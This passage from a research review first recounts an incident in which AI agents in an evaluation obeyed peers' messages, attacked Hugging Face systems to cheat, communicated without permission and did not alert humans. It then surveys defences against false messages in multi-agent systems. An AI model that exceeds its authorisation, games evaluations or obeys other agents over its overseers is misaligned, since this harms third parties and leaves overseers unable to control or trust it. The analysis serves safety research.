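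On these figures, most agents joined because they thought the attack would help them cheat on their own tasks. They seem to have treated their peers' messages more as information about an opportunity than as orders. But the labels cover only the reasons agents expressed, and seeing others take part may have influenced many more agents. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then justified continuing by saying that the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

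Individual cases show deference more clearly. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that had decided not to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead, although the other agent had no authority to approve the action.

Some agents even gave up their own chance of success. Wijk and colleagues describe coordinating agents that recruited others for experiments that would probably ruin the recruit's own task but might help the group cheat. One recruit agreed, then tried to delay. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise, and the recruit, which had earlier reasoned, "We should obey collective," appears to have gone ahead. Many of these recruits thought they had little to lose, because they had already seen an answer they were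 not supposed to have and believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway.

Other agents refused. One recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset, and the agent that suggested it dropped the idea. So agents could follow a peer's call for restraint as well as its encouragement. But Wijk and colleagues found that ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, and none tried to.

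### Subagents and team rewards

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation between AI systems, reports that OpenAI believes training models as subagents played an important role in making them defer to other agents. In this kind of training, an orchestrator agent divides a task among subagents, which learn to carry out its instructions.

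In its August summary of the incident, OpenAI connects training in teamwork to the agents' habit of contacting each other without permission, but does not say that this training caused them to obey each other. According to its technical report, OpenAI trains its leading models to delegate work to subagents and exchange information through an official tool. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool improvised other ways to communicate, and training then reinforced this. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

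Wijk and colleagues mention a researcher's suggestion that training in collaboration could explain why agents treated their peers' requests as instructions. They did not investigate this, because the scope they had agreed with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The link between subagent training and deference is therefore an informed judgement, not an experimental result.

*Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests another cause, which is that OpenAI trained groups of agents on their combined score. This could teach agents to sacrifice their own success for the group. Suppose five agents each have a 10% chance of solving their own task, and one of them can raise each of the others' chances to 20% by abandoning its own task. If each agent's reward is the number of tasks the group solves, the agent that gives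 up its task raises its expected reward from 0.5 to 0.8. If it is rewarded only for its own task, its expected reward falls from 0.1 to zero. An agent that learned to make such sacrifices under a shared reward might continue to make them in an evaluation that scores each agent separately.

The post offers only indirect evidence for this, including OpenAI's earlier use of team rewards for agents that played the video game Dota 2. One reader replied that subagent training could produce the same behaviour without a shared score. If a subagent earns reward when the orchestrator succeeds, it can do well by following the instructions it finds, without working out whom they benefit.

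The reader also pointed out that the two explanations predict different behavior. Agents trained on a team reward should sacrifice more when they expect the group to gain more, while agents trained to follow instructions should respond to orders and pressure. The incident includes examples of both. Many of the biggest sacrifices followed requests from coordinating agents, which fits the second explanation. But some of the first agents to run risky experiments had volunteered, and one that still hoped for a good score weighed the benefit to the group against its own risk and withdrew.

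### What else could explain the behaviour

The evaluation's conditions also make it hard to isolate the effect of teamwork training. OpenAI was not running its usual monitors of agents' reasoning, which helps explain why the activity continued for days but not why agents followed each other. The models' reduced tendency to refuse cybersecurity work, which Anderson also notes, is more relevant because it removed one reason to say no to a peer. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's standard instructions and software could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in this evaluation more than a hundredfold, so the same models might have been much less willing to follow their peers in normal use.

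Anderson also notes that agents were unlikely to find the messages unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Of the tasks that agents discussed with each other, 93% came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, which made up only 22% of the evaluation. The messages therefore reached agents that were stuck and already inclined to misbehave, and these agents may have followed their peers because the messages justified what they wanted to do. Agents with solvable tasks might have responded differently. OpenAI had also trained the research model for persistence as well as collaboration, according to a passage from its report that CyberScoop quotes, and a persistent agent with an impossible task has a reason to try whatever its peers suggest.

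Some deference probably arises without teamwork training. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) reviews studies in which language models gave up correct beliefs to agree with a majority or a confident peer. It adds that most methods for training several models together use fully collaborative groups, which give the models little practice with unreliable or hostile partners. Such training could therefore strengthen an existing tendency to defer.

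Language models can also come into conflict when their instructions differ. Anderson describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave several copies of its model Claude conflicting goals for the same codebase. The agents tried to shut each other down, and some used sabotage. They clearly would not follow just any peer that gave them an order, but the experiment does not show how they would have treated a peer that claimed to share their goal.

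To measure the effect of subagent training, researchers would need to compare how often versions of a model with and without it change their decisions after a peer's message. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) uses a suitable baseline, the decision the same model makes alone with an equal amount of computation. Wijk and colleagues could not run this kind of test on the research model because they could not query it.

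### How the incident compares with a learned code

Like the teams in Blumenkamp and Prorok's experiments, OpenAI's agents had trained in settings where acting on a partner's message usually helped, and then received messages in a setting where doing so could cause harm. If subagent training did cause the deference, the agents would have learned it much as a listener learns to follow an honest speaker's cards. The training would be less like a direct reward for positive listening, because subagents presumably earned their reward when following instructions led to success, not for every response to a message.

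OpenAI's agents, however, already knew what the words in their messages meant. Unlike the collector in Treasure Hunt, which could not recognise a false symbol in advance, many of them understood what their peers were proposing and knew that it was outside their task. They did not act on that judgement, so understanding the messages better would not have been enough to stop them.

Blumenkamp and Prorok's newcomer gained at its team-mates' expense, while most of OpenAI's agents shared the goal of passing the evaluation by cheating and often helped each other. The victims were Hugging Face and OpenAI. A test for manipulation that compares only the speaker's and listener's rewards would miss this harm, because neither company took part in the exchange.

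The recruits that gave up their own tasks come closest to being victims of manipulation. At least one of the agents pressing them argued that they had no score to lose. This was false, because OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its answer, so a recruit that already had the answer could have earned full marks by submitting it. But the recruiting agents held the same false belief about the scorer, so the recruits lost out because of a shared mistake rather than a lie.

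## How can agents use a channel without being at its mercy?

A listener that ignores every message cannot be misled, but it loses any benefit from the channel. In *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction*, Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained teams of agents to fight battles in the video game StarCraft II. In one scenario, a team of six that had trained with the channel won 57.9% of its battles when every message arrived and 6.1% when none did. A team trained without the channel might have done better than 6.1%, but few designers would accept a drop that large.

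Most defences are designed to keep part of the benefit of communication by giving the listener other evidence to weigh against a message. Some make the listener rely less on messages, and a few change what a liar can expect to gain.

### Voting over subsets of messages

*Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) presents a defence for agents that receive messages from several others. Suppose an agent receives nine messages at every step, and an attacker may have replaced two of them with anything it likes, but the agent does not know which two.

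The agent trains without any attacker. At each step it draws a random subset of k messages and learns to act on that subset and its own observations. After training, it runs this policy on every subset of k messages and takes the most common resulting action. If its actions are numbers, such as an acceleration, it takes the median.

A subset is clean if it contains no false message. The choice of k determines whether clean subsets are in the majority.

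| Messages per subset | Possible subsets | Clean subsets | Clean share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7 | 78% |
| 2 | 36 | 21 | 58% |
| 3 | 84 | 35 | 42% |
| 4 | 126 | 35 | 28% |

For numerical actions, the guarantee requires most subsets to be clean, so it holds for pairs but not for triples. When most subsets are clean, the median lies within the range of actions that clean subsets recommend. Subsets of one message always meet this condition if fewer than half of the messages are false.

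When the agent chooses among separate actions, the winning action needs more votes than all the contaminated subsets could cast. With pairs, that is at most 15 votes, so at least one clean pair must have voted for any action with 16. The agent can check this at every step. Sun and colleagues prove that if the condition always holds, the agent's total reward is no lower than the worst the trained policy could have earned from random subsets of honest messages.

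This guarantee still allows poor decisions. If all 15 contaminated pairs and one clean pair favour a bad action, and the other 20 clean pairs split evenly between two good ones, the bad action wins by 16 votes to 10. The median has a similar weakness. If some honest messages suggest steering left around an obstacle and others right, the median may be to drive straight into it.

For numerical actions, Sun and colleagues limit the possible loss of long-run reward to

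(ε_R + γ V_max ε_P) / (1 − γ).

Here γ is the discount factor and V_max is the largest long-run reward, in absolute value, that any policy can reach. ε_R measures how much actions in the permitted range can differ in immediate reward, and ε_P measures how much they can differ in the probabilities of what happens next. If γ is 0.99 and ε_P is only 0.01, the formula allows a loss of up to 99% of V_max. The bound is therefore informative only when the permitted actions have nearly identical consequences.

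The experimental results were more encouraging than the worst case. In one task, nine agents searched for food of their own colour and told each other where they had seen it. In another, ten distributors shared what their customers had ordered. In a third, nine agents each saw small patches of a handwritten digit and exchanged messages to identify it. Only the digit task used a learned code. Some attackers sent random or distorted messages, while others were trained to minimise one victim's reward.

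The strongest attacks sometimes left undefended agents worse off than agents with no channel. Agents that voted over pairs earned about as much with one or two false messages as with none. With three, the guarantee no longer applied, but the voting agents still did better than undefended agents.

Voting provided only part of this protection. Sun and colleagues also tested agents that consulted only some of the pairs, to save computation. In the food task, an agent that used a single random pair still earned much more under attack than an undefended agent. A single pair involves no vote, so learning to act on fewer messages must have helped by itself.

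### When only one speaker knows

Voting works because honest messages usually overlap. Its guarantee applies only when fewer than half of the messages are false. The door game has one speaker and therefore one message, so the guarantee does not apply if that message is false.

Adding speakers helps only if they have also seen the prize. Suppose nine agents send messages but only one knows where the prize is. Its message appears in 8 of the 36 pairs. If the other 28 pairs all lead the listener to the same default action, the informed speaker is outvoted whether it lies or tells the truth, so the listener avoids being misled by it but also can't use its information.

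Voting also fails if most of the agents share a bad aim. In the Hugging Face incident, most of the agents exchanging messages joined the attack, so a vote among them would have offered little protection.

Teams may also fail to develop the overlap that voting needs. *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in one system, 30% of the channels between agents carried nearly 70% of the communication. Its method, DMAC, trains an adversary to block as few channels as possible, choosing those whose loss hurts the team most. The team then retrains with those channels blocked, which forces it to spread its communication more evenly.

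Ma and colleagues applied DMAC to two communication systems in four tasks and compared it with two other defences. Against attackers that learned, it improved robustness by 48% to 82% for one system and by 54% to 99% for the other. The retrained teams also performed best when nobody attacked. But the adversary in DMAC's training silences speakers and does not forge their messages, so the agents learn to manage without any particular partner but get no practice in rejecting false messages.

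### Checking a message against the past

A listener with only one informed partner can still check whether a new message fits that partner's earlier ones. Hu and colleagues built a module called Herald that does this for learned codes. Engineers can add it to a trained team without changing the team's policies. Each message in their system contains 32 symbols, each with 32 possible values, plus the sender's latest action.

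Herald keeps a running summary of the team's state, based on the messages it has accepted. It uses this summary and the receiver's own information to predict the probability of each possible value in the next message. It then measures how far the actual message departs from the prediction. It also measures how uncertain the prediction was, because an unexpected message is less suspicious when the prediction was uncertain.

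A classifier turns these measurements into a trust score, then adjusts the score using the other messages received at that step, giving more weight to those that already look trustworthy. If the final score is below 0.5, Herald discards the message and uses its own prediction instead.

Hu and colleagues tested this in the six-agent scenario while 90% of honest messages were lost. Without an attacker, the team won 52.5% of its battles. The attackers then inserted messages with randomly changed symbols, old messages presented as new, or messages altered to change the receiver's action as much as possible. The last kind did the most damage but required inside knowledge of the receiver. For each kind of attack, a verifier trained on that kind restored the team's performance. Verification also worked when false messages were more frequent than in training, and when the attacker took over whole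 agents.

A real designer would not know which verifier to train. The attacks also were not optimized to get past the verifier, so the results do not show how well it would resist an attacker that made its messages look plausible.

Filtering sometimes hurt the team. When the attacker changed only 10 of a message's 33 parts, the team could win more often without the verifier than with it, and more often than when there was no attack. The altered messages always arrived, unlike most honest ones, and each still had 23 correct parts.

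Prediction is least useful when a message contains new information. In Treasure Hunt, the treasure reappears in a random tunnel, so an agent cannot use earlier messages to check whether a report of the treasure's new position is true.

### Judging speakers by what they do

Blumenkamp and Prorok's newcomer could send any message, but to earn its own reward it had to move around the grid where others might see it. Piazza and Behzadan used this movement to detect it. Their agents send their observations in readable form. The listener feeds a reported observation into its own policy to find out what it would have done in the sender's place, then compares that with what the sender does.

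The sender passes the test if

V(reported state, expected action) − V(reported state, observed action) ≤ ρ,

where V estimates the value of an action in that state and ρ is a fixed tolerance. For example, an agent that reports unvisited cells on its right and then heads left has probably misreported what it saw. The listener starts by trusting everyone. After each step it raises or lowers the probability that it will use a sender's messages, by an amount that depends on how often the sender has behaved that way so far.

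In the coverage task, this defence protected the team about as well as a filter trained to recognise the team's normal messages. It needed no training of its own and, unlike the filter, kept working after the team had adapted its code to the newcomer. Its errors were more often distrust of cooperative agents than trust in the newcomer.

The method requires the agents to share one policy or have access to each other's, and to have a way to estimate the value of actions. Piazza and Behzadan also assume that a third party can verify where each agent is. Using readable observations removes part of the appeal of an emergent code, because the agents no longer decide what to send.

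A liar can also pass the test by sending false messages that match its actions. A newcomer that wants to go left only has to report unvisited cells on the left. The newcomer in this experiment had trained against a team without the defence, so it had no reason to learn to do this.

### Depending less on messages

Once a filter accepts a false message, the listener is as exposed as before. The penalty on power that Piazza and colleagues adapted from Li and Dennis reduces the dependence itself. In simplified form, the power of a message is

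power = Q(h, m) − min Q(h, m′),

where Q is the listener's expected return, h is what it knows without the message, m is the message it received, and the minimum is over the hostile messages m′ it might have received instead. Training penalises the listener in proportion to this gap, with a weight λ.

In the coin game, the listener's average payoff is 2d with truthful messages and −2d with hostile ones, so the gap is 4d. The listening loss of Eccles and colleagues instead adds a bonus of 2dw for responding to messages. If a designer used both with an aligned partner, training would maximise

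2d + 2dw − 4dλ = 2d(1 + w − 2λ).

The listener stops following messages once λ exceeds ½ without the bonus, or 1 with a bonus of weight 1. Because the bonus encourages the listener to follow messages and the penalty discourages it, a designer might use the bonus to get a code started and add the penalty later. Piazza and colleagues did not test that combination.

The experiments used a simpler version. At each step, the agent received its normal reward plus λ times the reward it would have received if its partner had turned hostile for that step. This gives the hostile case λ/(1 + λ) of the total weight. In the task with the red and blue agents, λ was 0.75, so the hostile case had 43% of the weight. In the task with the predators, λ was 0.25, so it had 20%.

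In practice, the method is close to training with hostile partners, which probably explains why the two gave almost the same result in the task with the red and blue agents.

The penalty can help only if the listener has another acceptable way to do the task, and Piazza and colleagues chose their tasks with this in mind. Predators that distrust each other can still search for the prey themselves, while the listener in the door game can only guess.

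### Training against liars

The most obvious defence is to train an agent against the partners it should resist, and this has had mixed results. It worked in the task with the red and blue agents, where the message made only one claim. In Sun and colleagues' three tasks, it worked no better than having no defence. In the food task, they alternated ten times between training an attacker and training its victim. They suggest that the victims could not adapt because any of the many senders could be false, and the false messages could differ greatly from honest ones.

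Adversarial training may also teach an agent to resist only the opponent it trained against. Czempin and Gleave describe earlier work in which an adversarially trained agent withstood its training opponent but lost to a new one trained in the same way. They therefore trained each agent against a group of opponents that started from different random settings, alternating between improving the opponents and improving the agent.

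In Simple Push, the game with the useless cheap-talk channel, this made the aggressor much harder to exploit. Under attack, it did about as well as an ordinary aggressor against its usual opponent. Two training opponents were enough, and 16 brought no clear improvement. An adversary that trained for twice as long as the aggressor could still do slightly better against it than its original opponents.

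Czempin and Gleave suggest that two opponents were enough because the game allows only a few broad strategies. Laser Tag, in which two agents move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam, allows more. Adversaries needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to beat Laser Tag agents trained in the ordinary way. Training agents against 80 opponents took about 80 times as much computation and nearly doubled the time an adversary needed to beat them, but adversaries that kept training still won eventually.

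This kind of training mainly makes an exploit harder to find. That can be worthwhile if a designer can limit how often outsiders practise against the agent, for example by capping their requests. It offers less protection once someone has a copy of the agent to practise on.

Rewarding listeners for reaching true conclusions, as in the Among Us experiment, also prepares them for liars, provided the trainer knows the truth. Retraining can repair damage, as it did for the teams in the coverage task and for the links between language models, but someone has to notice the damage first.

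### Making lies unprofitable

Another approach is to leave the listener's trust unchanged but make betraying it leave the betrayer worse off. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) studies this in Diplomacy, a seven-player game of conquest. Before each turn, pairs of agents could agree to keep the peace or to make particular moves. All players then moved at the same time.

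Agents that could make binding agreements won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that could not communicate. When agreements were not binding, an agent that broke them whenever this seemed to its advantage won two to three times as often as agents that always kept them.

Kramár and colleagues tried two responses to a broken agreement. Some agents stopped negotiating with the offender for the rest of the game. Others punished it by choosing moves that maximised their own chance of winning minus the offender's, even though this lowered their own chance. Punishment worked better. When most players punished, agents that habitually broke agreements won less often than the others.

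The researchers then tuned a more patient agent to exploit six punishers. It broke an agreement only when the immediate gain was large enough and the other players had become too weak to retaliate effectively. At its best settings, it kept 99.7% to 99.8% of its agreements and won only 1.0% to 1.7% more often than the punishers.

When this agent did break an agreement, it did so late. In the version with peace agreements, the average break came on turn 82, in games that averaged 101 turns. This is because a late lie forfeits fewer rounds of trust. If a lie brings a gain of 5 and each remaining round of trust is worth 1, the agent gains by lying once fewer than five rounds remain. Sanctions therefore protect listeners least near the end of a relationship, and not at all in a single encounter.

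The punishers' neural networks stayed fixed throughout the experiments, but they could still respond to betrayal because their fixed policies included a rule for doing so. The same is true of the frozen language models that Piche and colleagues trained to withdraw cooperation from selfish partners. A frozen policy is defenceless only if its actions don't depend on how its partners have behaved.

These results depend on agreements with exact terms and on violations that everyone involved can see on the next turn, and a learned code provides neither. A listener that does badly after following a symbol may have been lied to or may have misread the code, and punishing honest partners for misunderstandings could destroy a useful channel. Punishment also hurts the agents that carry it out. Kramár and colleagues found that their population of punishers was only nearly stable, so agents that kept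 learning might gradually stop punishing.

If the listener can check messages, it may not need a long relationship. In Crawford and Sobel's budget problem, suppose the listener takes each report at face value but compares a share p of them with the true need, and fines the speaker F for any false one. The most profitable lie adds the bias b to the true figure, which raises the speaker's payoff by b². Lying does not pay if

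pF > b².

At a bias of 0.25, cheap talk conveys no information. If the listener checked one report in ten, a fine above 0.625 would make it best for the speaker to report the exact truth. At a bias of 0.05 and the same rate of checking, a fine above 0.025 would be enough.

Penalising messages can have a similar effect, but the penalty has to fall mainly on false ones. If honest messages are penalised too, the agents may never develop a code. In Skyrms's signalling game, small penalties for sending and listening were enough to make babbling self-enforcing. Binding offers, such as the visible proposals in Cao and colleagues' negotiation game, avoid this problem because they mainly penalise senders who did not mean them.

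Checks only work if the checker can read what the listener will act on. The verifier in Brito and Baquero's latent system could not do this. The listener must also check, which GPT-OSS-120B did not do when its partner misstated the rules of rock, paper, scissors.

### The price in cooperation

These defences differ most in what they cost a team whose members are all honest.

| Defence | Effect on honest teams | Other costs |
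|---|---|---|
| Voting over subsets (Sun and colleagues) | Reward falls as the subsets get smaller | With pairs from nine messages, the policy runs 36 times per step |
| Spreading communication (Ma and colleagues) | Performance improved | Retraining and slightly more communication |
| Checking against past messages (Hu and colleagues) | The verifier may reject honest messages | One verifier for each kind of attack |
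| Checking against behaviour (Piazza and Behzadan) | The team loses messages from members it wrongly distrusts | Readable observations, shared policies and verified positions |
| Penalty on power (Piazza and colleagues) | Reward fell from 1.000 to 0.464 in one task, and success stayed at 100% in another | Hostile messages to train with |
| Training against many opponents (Czempin and Gleave) | Not measured, because the games were zero-sum | With 80 opponents, about 80 times the computation |
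| Sanctions (Kramár and colleagues) | None while everyone keeps agreements | Punishers give up some of their own chances |

Sanctions do little harm among honest partners because the agents change their behaviour only after a breach. Voting limits the agent's information at every step, since each decision rests on fewer messages than the agent received. Sun and colleagues suggest training several policies for different subset sizes and switching to smaller subsets only when the risk is higher. Identifying attackers also allows larger subsets. In a team of 30 with three attackers, the largest subset that satisfies their condition for numerical actions has five messages. If the agent can identify and exclude one attacker, it can use eight.

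How much agents lose by depending less on messages varies with the task. The penalty on power hurt the red and blue agents because their quickest solution required trust, whereas the predators had another way to succeed.
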